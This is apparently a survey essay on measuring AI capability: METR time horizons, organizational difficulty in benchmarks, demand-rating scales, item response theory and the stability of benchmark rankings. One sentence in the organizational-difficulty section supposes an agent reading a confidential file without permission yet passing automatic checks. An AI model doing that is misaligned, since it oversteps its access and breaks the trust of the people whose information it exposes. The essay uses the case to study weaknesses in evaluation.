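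They also estimated an ability score for each system without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to the horizons from METR's straight-line method. This suggests that the published horizons are a good index of ability on METR's tasks, but less trustworthy as measures of human time.

Tasks that take people the same time can still differ greatly in how hard they are for an AI system. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, an agent based on GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If only length mattered, the agent would have had mixed results on most of these tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all 26 systems: in 83% of cases, a system's repeated attempts at a task either all succeeded or all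 failed, whereas the simple formula with independent attempts predicts about 60%. Many of the outcomes evidently depend on something other than length, which we can't identify from human working time.

A task designer cannot change how long a task takes people without changing something else about it. To turn a one-hour repair into a two-hour one, the designer might add files, hide the fault better or remove the documentation. Each change could add the same hour for a person but affect an AI quite differently. Human time therefore fails the second condition, that a parameter can be set separately, and is more useful for choosing tasks than for varying them.

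Horizons also don't show how a task's parts combine. With the 60-minute horizon and a β of 0.6, the formula gives an agent a 35% chance of completing a two-hour task, but the agent would complete both of two independent one-hour tasks only 25% of the time. These figures are consistent, because METR's two-hour tasks are not meant to be two separate jobs. Still, an evaluator cannot work out the chance of completing the whole task by adding up the times of its parts, and Thórisson and colleagues wanted decomposition to allow that kind of prediction.

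Human working time predicts AI success less dependably outside software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, with less robust data. METR found similar exponential growth across domains but very different horizons, and it expects horizons for all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. For video understanding, human time was only weakly related to AI success. Nguyen and Fithian report that Mertens and colleagues also found a weak relation across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. So a tester who knows that a task takes two hours, but not what kind of task it is, can predict rather little.

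### Messy tasks and missing scores

METR's timed tasks are self-contained and have success criteria that a program can check. METR calls them much "cleaner" than most paid work, which tends to involve other people and results that no algorithm can score.

In the 2025 study, METR tried to measure this difference by rating its longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether a mistake is irreversible, whether the environment changes by itself and whether the agent must coordinate with others in real time. The average task had only about three of these factors. For each additional factor, success was roughly 8 percentage points lower than the task's length would predict. However, models were improving about as quickly on the messier half of the tasks as on the cleaner half. METR later found that agents also did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole than when a program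 scored it.

One possible defence of the measure, suggested by these results, is that messy work lowers the horizon but leaves its growth much the same. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes this with data from OpenAI and Google on how well AI does the companies' own research work. Naam compares their figures with a METR-style horizon extrapolated from a general index of AI capability. For the same models, the extrapolated horizon at 80% success is 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. For the best models as of September, it is 26.7 hours, which Naam puts at 133 times OpenAI's estimate (implying about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Naam also reports that OpenAI's in-house horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations had predicted.

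METR did not measure the 26.7 hours itself, and it has never said that its horizons apply to all of a company's work. Naam's article also responds to several critics, including some who suspect that a share of the in-house tasks are impossible. Impossible tasks could lower the 80% horizon much more than the 50% horizon. If 15% of tasks at every length were impossible, the agent with a 60-minute horizon would have to succeed at 94% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall. Its 80% horizon would drop from 12 minutes to about 2.4, although its ability had not changed, while its 50% horizon would drop only from 60 minutes to about 40. If a fifth or more were impossible, no agent could reach 80% at any length.

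Impossible tasks could therefore explain much or very little of the gap, depending on how common they are. They explain the slow growth less well, unless they became more common between June and October. Four months is a short period for judging a trend, but this is the most direct evidence on whether METR's growth rate carries over to messy work.

METR has started to test such work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two of the November tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The staff did rate the evaluation designs of newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for those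 of a year earlier. Such ratings can show improvement, but METR would have to decide which designs count as a success before it could place them on the time axis. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish.

### Organizational difficulty

"Messiness" covers many things. Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026), in *Harder than the Task*, isolate the part that comes from working in an organization. Their example is an employee who has to determine the official service dates of staff after a merger. The calculation may be trivial, but the information is spread across a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and former employees. Some sources may conflict, some information may be confidential, and there is a deadline.

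*Technical difficulty*, in their terms, is the difficulty that remains once the worker has been given the objective, the inputs and the authority to act. *Organizational difficulty* arises when the worker must find these, reconcile them or obtain them from others. The two can vary independently. Solving a complex engineering problem from a complete specification is hard only technically, the service-dates task is hard only organizationally, and designing a clinical trial for a new drug is hard in both ways.

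The taxonomy has four layers. The first is the *structure of work*, meaning the conditions around the task, such as information being held by several people. These conditions create *coordination requirements*, in this case gathering the information and resolving conflicts. An organization helps workers meet these requirements through *governance mechanisms*, such as a shared database or a rule about whom to ask. The last layer, *performance outcomes*, includes whether the answer is right and whether the worker kept confidences, respected other people's right to decide and finished on time. An agent that found the correct service date by reading a confidential file without permission would do the job badly but still pass most automatic checks.

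The researchers then looked for the structure of work in 522 prominent benchmarks drawn from two public indices, award-winning or highlighted conference papers, and the publications of five AI companies. Claude Opus 5.5 read the paper or web page describing each benchmark, labelled the benchmark on six dimensions, and quoted text to support every label. The labels distinguish between mentioning a condition, building it into the benchmark, and measuring its effect separately.

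| Dimension | What it concerns | Benchmarks that build it in | Most common form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task interdependence | Whether the task depends on other activities | 19 (4%) | Activities that depend on each other |
| Information structure | Who or what holds the necessary knowledge | 66 (13%) | Contradictory sources |
| Authority structure | Who may request, decide, approve or overrule | 27 (5%) | Formal authority |
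| Temporal structure | When and in what order things must happen | 34 (7%) | A required sequence |
| Incentive structure | Whether the people involved want the same thing | 44 (8%) | Conflicting interests |
| Environmental dynamism | Whether conditions change during the work | 45 (9%) | Changing conditions |

Sixty percent of the benchmarks' descriptions mention at least one of the six dimensions, but only 23% of the benchmarks build one in and 16% measure one separately. The share that build one in has risen from 1 of 49 benchmarks published before 2023 to 42 of 129 in 2026. Even realistic benchmarks can lack all six. GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks, lacks them because the agent works alone with all the relevant materials.

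The benchmarks that do include these conditions mostly repeat a few situations. Authority is often a written policy that the agent must follow. None of the 27 benchmarks in the authority row includes what organization theorists call real authority, where the person with the relevant knowledge effectively decides, regardless of the official chart. Colleagues hold some of the necessary knowledge in only 4 of the 66 benchmarks with an information structure, and only 2 include tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot easily put into words.

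Claude labelled the benchmarks from descriptions, not the tasks themselves, so it would miss an approval step that a benchmark's makers never wrote about. The gap is in the benchmarks that get the most attention, as organizational benchmarks are not rare in general. When the researchers deliberately chose 523 conference papers about organizations or games, 77% of the benchmarks had at least one dimension. The absence of a condition from a benchmark also doesn't show that AI systems would handle it badly.

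Some evidence that they might comes from τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark whose first author is also Barres. Agents succeeded substantially less often when they had to guide a simulated user through the work than when they could act alone. One could test the service dates in the same way, with all the documents in the prompt in one version and spread among simulated colleagues in the other. Barres and colleagues recommend this approach of keeping the technical task approximately constant while varying the organizational conditions. It is very close to what the Reykjavik group had asked for.

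The Reykjavik group's 2015 list of properties for test environments included the number of other agents, but Barres and colleagues would not consider that parameter sufficient. Ten colleagues who work separately may need less coordination than two who must keep adjusting to each other. For Barres and colleagues, the pattern of dependencies matters more than the number of people, and the six dimensions cannot be scored on a single scale.

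Human working time does not capture these conditions well either. A nurse may need only a minute to give a routine dose of medicine, but a physician must first order it and a pharmacist must check it. Timing only the nurse's own work leaves out the organizational part of the task, while timing everything from the first request to the dose makes the task look harder when the pharmacy is slow, even if the nurse only has to wait.

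## Scales of what a task demands

A tax return and a database repair may each take a skilled person two hours, yet an AI system may manage one and fail at the other. The different abilities they require might explain why. The tax return requires knowledge of tax law and some arithmetic, while the repair requires knowledge of databases and a lot of logical reasoning. If evaluators rated the demands of every task on the same scales, they could compare very different tasks, as Thórisson and colleagues wanted.

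*AI Evaluation* (Hernández-Orallo, 2014) distinguishes two ways to evaluate AI. *Task-oriented* evaluation judges a system by the tasks its designers built it to do. Evaluators can use a set of problems, contests between systems, or human judges, as in the Turing test. *Ability-oriented* evaluation characterises a system by its cognitive abilities. A chess program needs only task-oriented evaluation, because its users know what it will do. A general assistant gets tasks that nobody listed in advance, so its past results are useful only if something carries over to the next task. Abilities are meant to do this. Evaluators can't observe an ability directly, so they have to infer it from performance on tasks, and for that they need to know what the tasks demand.

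### Item response theory

Psychologists have long made such inferences about people with *item response theory*. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give its standard formula:

chance of success = σ(*a*(θ − *b*)),

where θ is the test-taker's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* sets how sharply the question separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. The equations that Ho and colleagues fitted to benchmarks, and Krsteski and Meyer to agent tasks, are close relatives.

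The formula can compare systems that answered different questions. Suppose that *a* is 1 throughout. System A correctly answers 73% of a set of questions with difficulty 0, which puts its ability at 1. System B correctly answers 50% of a set with difficulty 2, which puts its ability at 2. B has the lower score but the higher ability. On a question with difficulty 1.5, the formula gives A a 38% chance of answering correctly and B a 62% chance.

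However, this works only if both sets of difficulties are on the same scale. If no test-taker has tried questions from both sets, an analyst could subtract 2 from the difficulty of every question in B's set and from B's ability, and every prediction would stay the same. B's ability would then be 0, which is lower than A's. Other test-takers have to link the sets by trying questions from both, though A and B don't need to share any questions. The estimates also depend on who those test-takers are, which is awkward in AI because developers keep adding new systems.

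### Eighteen rubrics

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, avoid this problem by rating the demands of a question from its text. *Nature* published a version of the study in 2026 (AlphaGalileo, *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*). The study's 18 rubrics define demand levels from 0 (none) to 5+ (very high) and illustrate them with examples. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and "mind modelling" (working out what others believe or want). Five cover knowledge, from elementary school to graduate level.

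The other two scales are atypicality, which is how unlikely the question is to have appeared elsewhere, and volume, which rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person needs. METR's one measure of a task is therefore close to volume, just one of these 18 scales. A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the chance that a guess will be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

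The same question can be at very different levels on different scales. One example in the rubrics, a problem about cutting a 2,019-sided polygon into pieces, is at level 5+ for logical reasoning but only level 1 for spatial reasoning, because the spatial rubric counts only what the easiest way of solving the problem requires.

Zhou and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. For each rating, it received one rubric and one question, reasoned step by step and gave a whole number from 0 to 5. To check these ratings, five of the researchers rated a sample of 50 questions per scale, with three people rating each question. They discussed any question on which their ratings differed by two levels or more, and settled the rest by majority vote. GPT-4o's agreement with the resulting ratings averaged 0.86, on an index where 1 is perfect agreement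 and 0 is what random ratings would produce, and researchers usually consider 0.7 good enough.

This is less precise than it sounds, because two raters who always differed by exactly one level would still score about 0.83 by the usual formula for the index. One level is a large step, since Zhou and colleagues intended each step up a level to mean that roughly a tenth as many people could solve the question as at the level below. People who helped design the study may also interpret its rubrics more similarly than outsiders would.

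### A question rated by hand

Consider this question: "A vet must give a 20-kilogram dog 15 milligrams of a drug per kilogram of body weight. The owner's other dog weighs 30 kilograms. The syrup contains 60 milligrams per millilitre. How many millilitres does the first dog need?" The answer is 5. On eleven of the scales, a reasonable rating would be:

| Scale | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and scan | 1 | The text is short, with little to search through |
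| Verbal comprehension | 2 | The reader has to connect a few plain statements |
| Identifying relevant information | 1 | Only the second dog is irrelevant |
| Quantitative reasoning | 2 | The sum resembles the rubric's example of scaling up a recipe |
| Logical reasoning | 1 | The solver applies a simple procedure to given facts |
| Knowledge of formal sciences | 1 | Elementary arithmetic is enough |
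| Knowledge of applied sciences | 0 | The question supplies the dose |
| Mind modelling, spatial reasoning, knowledge of natural sciences, knowledge of social sciences | 0 | The question needs none of these |

Some of these ratings are debatable. The second dog could justify a 2 for identifying relevant information, and a rater who notices that the question is about medicine might give more than 0 for applied sciences.

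A tester can change some of these levels almost independently. Deleting the second dog from the question would lower the demand for identifying relevant information. If the question named the drug but left out the dose, the solver would need veterinary knowledge, perhaps at level 4, while the arithmetic would stay the same. Putting ten such sums into one question and requiring ten correct answers would give a system more chances to make a mistake without demanding harder reasoning, much as adding disks does in the Tower of Hanoi. Zhou and colleagues call this *amalgamation*, and they include volume as a separate scale partly to account for it.

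### What the ratings explain and predict

The ratings show that many benchmarks measure more than their makers intended. A Chinese civil service examination used as a test of logical reasoning also makes considerable demands on most of the other scales, so a low score could have many causes. The questions in three tests of reasoning about time cover too narrow a range of levels to separate stronger systems from weaker ones. *KLEAR* (2026) found a similar mismatch in three Korean benchmarks, using its own two scales for knowledge and its application. Of 7,340 questions, 61.7% needed specialised professional knowledge, but in 61.1% the answer was the fact or rule the test-taker had to recall.

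Zhou and colleagues also used the ratings to estimate the abilities of 15 language models. For each level of a scale, they kept only questions whose demands on the other scales were no higher, and plotted the model's success rate. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences, based on about 3,800 questions, of which it answered 62% correctly. If a tester added hundreds of copies of the hardest questions, the share of correct answers would drop below 40%, but the estimated ability would stay at 4.3.

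Larger models scored higher on knowledge, and reasoning models scored higher on logic, mathematics and identifying relevant information. Reasoning models also did better at mind modelling, though only about 300 questions tested it. Abilities above 5 are less certain. To fit the curves, the researchers added an artificial point at level 20, where they assumed zero success, and gave it half the total weight.

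Zhou and colleagues tested whether the ratings can predict which questions a model will get right. For each model, they trained a simple statistical predictor on the 19 numbers for each question. They compared it with a predictor based on numerical representations of the question's words, and with a small language model that they retrained to predict success from the text. The table gives each predictor's AUC, which is the probability that it ranks a question the model got right above one it got wrong. Random guessing would score 0.5.

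| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Word representations | Retrained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| From new tasks | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

The ratings predict success no better than the retrained model on familiar tasks, but they do better on new ones. Their predicted success rates were also closer to the actual rates, with an average gap of about 4 percentage points on new benchmarks, compared with 12 for the retrained model. Krsteski and Meyer warned that pooling strong and weak agents inflates the AUC, but that does not happen here because each predictor covers only one model.

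GPT-4o was both the rater and one of the 15 models, and its results were the easiest to predict. It may have given high ratings to whatever was hard for it. But this is probably not the main reason its results were so predictable, since the two predictors that did not use its ratings also predicted its results best on familiar tasks.

The results for reasoning models are less encouraging. For OpenAI's o1, the AUC fell from 0.853 on familiar tasks to 0.710 on new benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.882 to 0.826. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop partly to a shortage of very hard questions. If they are right, the scales will need extending as models improve.

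### Profiles for workplace tasks

In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (August 2026), Prunty, Tešić and colleagues used demand ratings to study which parts of a job an AI system could do. They wrote rubrics for 18 basic capabilities, including working memory, planning, language and understanding other people's emotions. Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, then rated questions from 22 benchmarks, of which 19,535 were usable.

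The two raters hardly agreed on two capabilities, attention and remembering to do something later, so the researchers dropped both. They merged the remaining 16 into eight groups, because questions that demanded one capability in a group usually demanded the others too. Without questions that demand one such capability but not the others, nobody can tell which one a system lacks.

To estimate a system's profile, the researchers subtract each demand from the matching capability and then combine the differences. Suppose a system has a level of 5 in language and 2 in planning, and a task demands 2 and 3. The differences are 3 and −1. If strengths make up for weaknesses, one can take the average, 1, which means a 73% chance of success. If the weakest ability decides the outcome, the relevant number is −1 and the chance is 27%. Prunty and colleagues use a compromise that gives extra weight to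 the weakest ability, and in this example the chance is about 42%. (All three figures leave out a constant that the model adds to every result.)

The researchers were unsure whether this method could measure capabilities that nearly every question requires at a low level. Every question in their collection requires some language ability, for instance, and 97% require it at level 1 or 2. When a system fails such a question, the cause could be weak language ability or any of the question's other demands. To test the method, they ran a *recovery analysis*. They invented 20 systems with known capability profiles, simulated their answers and checked whether the method could recover the profiles.

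The correlation between the true and estimated levels of language was 0.67 with plain averaging and 0.90 with the compromise rule, probably because a weak ability causes failures in a more distinctive pattern under that rule. For factual memory, which almost every item also demands, it rose from 0.73 to 0.92. So an ability can be estimated even when almost every item makes a low demand on it, at least when systems behave exactly as the model assumes. The simulation could not test that assumption, because the same model generated and analysed the answers. The assumption matters most for strong systems. The six real systems had an average estimated language level of about 4, although almost no item demanded more than level 3, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

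The analysis also revealed an ambiguity like the one with systems A and B. Raising all of a system's capabilities and lowering the model's constant by the same amount leaves every prediction unchanged. When the researchers estimated a separate constant for each simulated system, they recovered its relative strengths and weaknesses well but its overall level hardly at all, with a correlation of 0.12. Using one constant for all the systems raised the correlation to 0.98. But they had simulated the systems with a common constant, and real systems may not have one.

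The six real systems, from Google and OpenAI, had similar profiles. They were strongest in factual memory, language and social understanding, and weakest in planning, reasoning about how to use things, and keeping track of objects. Gemini 3.1 Pro stood out in planning, where it scored 4.25 and the next best system scored 2.37.

For the other half of the comparison, 410 employees in six kinds of work each chose their five most important activities from a list of 18. For each activity, they divided 100 points among the five capabilities it needed most. Planning, language and several kinds of memory were important in almost every activity. As a result, the ranking of the systems hardly changed across activities, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came first in all 18. The scores are therefore more useful for choosing between AI systems than for deciding which activities to hand over to them.

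Prunty and colleagues acknowledge the more basic limitation that the employees rated importance, not demand. Language is essential for reading out a list of opening hours, but even a weak language model has enough of it. The scores therefore do not give the probability that a system will succeed, and the researchers recommend them only for choosing which uses to try first. They wanted to rate workplace tasks with the same rubrics as the benchmark questions, but no collection of tasks exists for most jobs.

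### Comparison without a shared test

Thórisson and colleagues hoped that a theory of tasks would let evaluators compare systems that had not taken the same test. Demand scales suggest a way to do this. Suppose one language model has answered only law questions and another only medical questions. An evaluator could select the questions in each set that mainly demand logical reasoning, find the level of demand at which each model succeeds half the time, and compare the two levels. The evaluator would not need results from other test-takers to link the sets, because the rubrics supply a common scale.

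Neither study tried this, since all the systems in each took the same questions. The closest evidence comes from Zhou and colleagues' predictions for new benchmarks. The predicted success rates differed from the actual ones by 4 percentage points on average, and the gap would probably have been larger if a level 3 in one benchmark meant something quite different from a level 3 in another. But errors in opposite directions could partly cancel out in that figure. The hope looks realistic for comparing language models on questions with a definite answer, though only a direct test could confirm it.

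Such comparisons work only if a level means the same for every system. The rubrics define levels by what people find demanding, and AI systems may succeed in other ways. Prunty and colleagues give the example of programming, where people rely heavily on planning but AI systems often succeed by matching patterns. AI systems may also have knowledge that few people have. The rubric for natural sciences puts the six types of quark at level 5+ because people usually learn about them at graduate school, if at all, but a language model has probably read the list many times.

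Levels on different scales may not be equivalent either. When Zhou and colleagues select questions whose other demands are no higher than the one being studied, they assume that a 4 in logical reasoning is comparable to a 4 in social knowledge. Prunty and colleagues do not assume this of their own levels. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) tries to make levels comparable across scales by estimating what share of the world's population could answer each question and converting that share into a level. Without such a conversion, even the rule of thumb is ambiguous. A question that one person in ten can answer would be at level 2 by Zhou and colleagues' main rule, but at level 1 by the rule they use for guessing.

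The demands must also predict success, and Romero-Alvarado and colleagues show that ability is sometimes not enough. Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5, so the second is best. A reckless system may choose the third and an overcautious one the first, even if both can do the arithmetic. Success requires a tendency that is neither too strong nor too weak, so they model it by multiplying a rising S-shaped curve by a falling one. Tendencies and capabilities together predicted success better than either did alone.

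The rubrics also cover only part of AI. In *Just aware enough*, Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) compare a swarm of firefighting drones with a neural network that reads medical images, and argue that any fair evaluation of both must suit each system's domain while allowing comparison at the level of abilities. Zhou and colleagues' scales do not yet allow such an evaluation, because they apply only to text and leave out navigation and robotics.

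Demand levels meet the five conditions for a test parameter fairly well. A tester can rate them without running the system under test, and can sometimes change one without changing the others. Many different language models usually succeed less often as a level rises. But each model needs its own curve, and the range of validity is still uncertain for reasoning models and for work that does not consist of separate questions.

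### Does evaluation need a theory of capability?

A tester who has rated every question still needs a rule for turning right and wrong answers into a claim about ability. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that evaluators always use such a rule but rarely state it. Someone who reports an average score as a measure of capability assumes that every question is equally informative and that errors are random. Jo and Wilson call these assumptions a *theory of capability*.

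One alternative is item response theory, in which success on a hard question gives more information about a strong system than success on an easy one. Cognitive diagnostic models instead list the skills each question requires, such as addition and subtraction for 3 + 4 − 1. They allow for slips by test-takers who have the skills and lucky guesses by those who don't. A Bayesian network can add links between skills, so that weakness in one helps to explain weakness in another.

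All of these were designed for people, whose mistakes researchers can more reasonably treat as random. A language model's answer may change systematically with the wording of a question. Most benchmarks word each question only one way, and often the same few people write the questions, so such errors may not cancel out in the average.

Jo and Wilson tested how much the choice of theory matters. They gave seven small open models eight kinds of task, such as finding rhymes, recommending films and recognising sarcasm, each with several wordings, and analysed the answers under four theories. Average scores and item response theory mostly ranked the models in the same order. But one model was equally accurate on two tasks, and item response theory estimated its ability as lower on one of them because that task's questions were easier.

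The two theories based on skills produced different scores for social reasoning from the same models and the same answers. In the simpler one, only weak social reasoning could explain poor film recommendations. The Bayesian network included world knowledge as an additional skill, which accounted for part of the failure, so the models' scores for social reasoning were much higher.

This shows that a conclusion about a specific ability can depend on the evaluator's assumptions. The experiment cannot identify the right assumptions, and Jo and Wilson do not claim that any of the theories is correct. They ask evaluators to state what a higher score means, what structure the tasks have and which sources of variation they have allowed for. They also ask evaluators to check whether other plausible theories lead to the same conclusion. Jo and Wilson answer critics who care only about predicting results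 in real use by arguing that an explicit theory helps clarify what a score can predict.

A theory of capability starts from the system instead of the problem, but in practice it and a theory of tasks need each other. The disagreement about social reasoning came from two accounts of what recommending a film requires, which is a question about the task. An evaluator could investigate the disagreement by adding all the necessary facts about the films to the question and changing nothing else. If the models then did much better, their failures would more likely be due to missing knowledge than to poor social reasoning. Conversely, a complete list of a task's demands does not show whether strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. Thórisson and colleagues left that question to a separate theory of agents.

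## Evaluating without a theory of tasks

Speech recognition, machine translation and image classification improved for decades without a theory of tasks or of capability. Researchers competed on shared tests and kept the methods that scored best. A critic of the 2016 argument could say that evaluators should run better competitions, sample tasks from real life, or check that their tests measure the abilities they are named after, and that none of this requires a theory of tasks.

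### Shared tests and stable rankings

In the mid-1980s, Fred Jelinek at IBM helped to develop the *common task framework*. With sponsorship from DARPA, the US military's research agency, it soon spread through speech recognition and machine translation. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, relay the statistician David Donoho's account of its three elements:

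1. A public set of training data, with the correct label for each example.
2. Competitors who share one task, which is to find a rule that predicts the labels.
3. A referee who scores the rules that the competitors submit.

The framework was partly a reaction against theory, following an influential complaint that the field was falling for the "glamour" of would-be theories instead of looking at performance. Researchers who had updated their results about twice a year could now test an idea every hour. Breakthroughs remained rare, but everyone could see the small improvements add up. Nobody had to know what makes a sentence hard to transcribe, because every competitor was tested on the same sentences.

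*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) examines why this worked. In an essay of the same title, Hardt accepts most of the usual complaints, including that developers learn to exploit benchmarks and that scores do not carry over to new data. Machine-learning researchers also put test data on the internet, although statisticians advise keeping it locked away. Hardt defends benchmarks on the grounds that the ranking of models carries over to new data even when their scores do not.

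The best-known evidence concerns ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that was central to computer vision in the 2010s. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a second test set of 10,000 images. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and gave the people who checked the labels the original instructions. Every model did worse:

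| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

The losses, mostly 11 to 14 percentage points, were equivalent to about five years of progress, but the order hardly changed. A straight line describes the relation well:

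new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2.

A model with 80% accuracy on the old images should get about 69% on the new ones, and a model with 70% should get about 58%, so the better model stays ahead. Because the slope is above 1, the best models lost slightly less accuracy than the others. This counts against the suspicion that years of competition had merely fitted the models to the old test images, since the newest models would then have lost the most.

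Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidates, they recovered the original scores almost exactly. So a detail of how people selected the images had changed every score by more than ten points. Someone choosing between two classifiers could ignore that detail, but it would matter to someone who needed to know how often a classifier would be wrong.

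Hardt describes a more severe test, a dataset called ImageNot. It contains noisy images from the web and matches ImageNet only in size. When researchers trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, they ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

### Rankings of language models

The competitors in these comparisons learned from the same training data. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) objects that rankings are stable only under this condition. Language model developers choose their own data and often keep it secret.

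*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) compared the rankings of 61 language models on 24 benchmarks. It measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which, if there are no ties, is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ was 0.52, so two benchmarks disagreed, on average, about the order of roughly one in four pairs of models. The two mathematics benchmarks agreed only slightly more, with a τ of 0.55.

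In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) identify one cause: developers increasingly train models on material that resembles benchmark tasks. This differs from leaking the test questions, and the researchers do not consider it malpractice, but it favours the models that have had the most such training. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave every model the same extra training for each benchmark before testing it. The average τ rose to 0.76, which means that two benchmarks ranked about one pair of models in eight differently, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For the two mathematics benchmarks, τ reached 0.84.

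This result supports the view that evaluation can do without a theory of tasks, because the researchers removed a distortion through experimental control without first working out what any task requires. But the models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and the rankings describe what models can do after extra training. A customer who uses a model as released may still care more about the first set of rankings.

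The method also needs suitable training data, which many benchmarks lack. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, need only one labelled example. The model trains first on that example and then on the test questions without their answers, treating its own most common answer to each question as correct. Developers had trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model further for reasoning, and the reported scores of these versions on mathematics tests averaged about 27 percentage points above the original's. Wang and Heckel's procedure nearly eliminated the gap, although a version that had been trained on a stronger model's answers kept an advantage.

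Equal preparation cannot remove every disagreement between benchmarks. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) compares two cybersecurity benchmarks that both ask models to rate software vulnerabilities and to identify attackers. The benchmarks rank the same ten models quite differently, with a τ of 0.29 for rating vulnerabilities and 0.24 for identifying attackers. The benchmarks also differ in how they extract a model's answer, treat alternative names for the same attacker, and award points.

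Combining many tasks into one ranking adds another problem, which Hardt compares to designing a voting system. Suppose that model A beats model B on three of five tasks, and evaluators rank models by their average place. A averages 1.4 and B averages 1.6, so A leads. Then evaluators add a weaker model, C, which comes last on those three tasks but finishes between B and A on the other two. A's average place falls to 1.8 while B's stays at 1.6, so B now leads, although neither model has changed. Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular benchmarks can reorder the leaders in this way.

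### Sampling from work and games

If rankings depend so much on the choice of tasks, evaluators could choose the tasks that people need done. OpenAI did this for office work in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), starting with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output. In each sector, the researchers selected the mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages, normally five. They had GPT-4o classify every task that a government database lists for an occupation. An occupation counted as mostly digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, with more weight for tasks that are relevant, important or frequent.

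This gave 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work, and other experts reviewed the tasks. A task takes a professional seven hours on average. To score an AI system, experts in the occupation compare its work with a human's without being told which is which. In 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 had the best result, matching or beating the human's work in 47.6% of comparisons on 220 public tasks. That model is long out of date, but the sampling method is still instructive.

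If evaluators draw tasks at random from a defined population, the average result on the sample estimates the average for the population, whatever makes the tasks hard. When each task gives one yes-or-no result and the success rate is near 50%, the 95% margin of error for *n* tasks is about 98/√*n* percentage points. It is about 7 points for 220 tasks, 18 for 30 tasks, and 44 for five. The 220 public tasks would be enough for an estimate across all 44 occupations, but the five from any one occupation would be too few for a useful estimate of that occupation's average.

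GDPval meets the condition only loosely, because professionals chose which of their work to turn into tasks. It also leaves out manual work and tasks that need proprietary software, extensive tacit knowledge or communication with other people, so its results cannot be extended to such work. When Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of the context from the prompts in a separate experiment, the model they tested did worse. They learned this by varying a property of the tasks, as the Reykjavik group recommends, not from the sample itself.

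In *AI GAMESTORE*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) propose evaluating AI on games sampled from the "Multiverse of Human Games". This population contains every game that people could invent and enjoy, weighted by how likely people are to create and spread it. They argue that people design games to prepare for real challenges, so a system that could learn any such game as well as a person, in the same time, would have something like human general intelligence.

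Their first sample is much narrower than that. They took games from the top charts of Apple's App Store in 15 countries and from the gaming platform Steam, and kept those with at least 10,000 reviews and a rating above 4.5 out of 5. A language model then screened out games that are unsuitable for playing in a few minutes, have no measurable score, or require special knowledge, as poker does. Another model wrote simplified versions of the remaining 100 games, and the researchers played and corrected them.

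People and seven AI models played each game for two minutes, with the game pausing every second for the models. The best model reached 8.5% of the typical human score. Slow reactions were probably not the main reason for the models' low scores, because they did about as badly on games that need little timing.

The 8.5% depends partly on how the researchers combine scores. They raise any result below 1% of the human median to 1%, then take a geometric mean, which gives very low results a lot of influence. A model that scores 30% on 65 games and zero on the other 35 would get 9.1% by this method. With a minimum of 0.1%, it would get 4.1%, and an ordinary average would give it about 20%.

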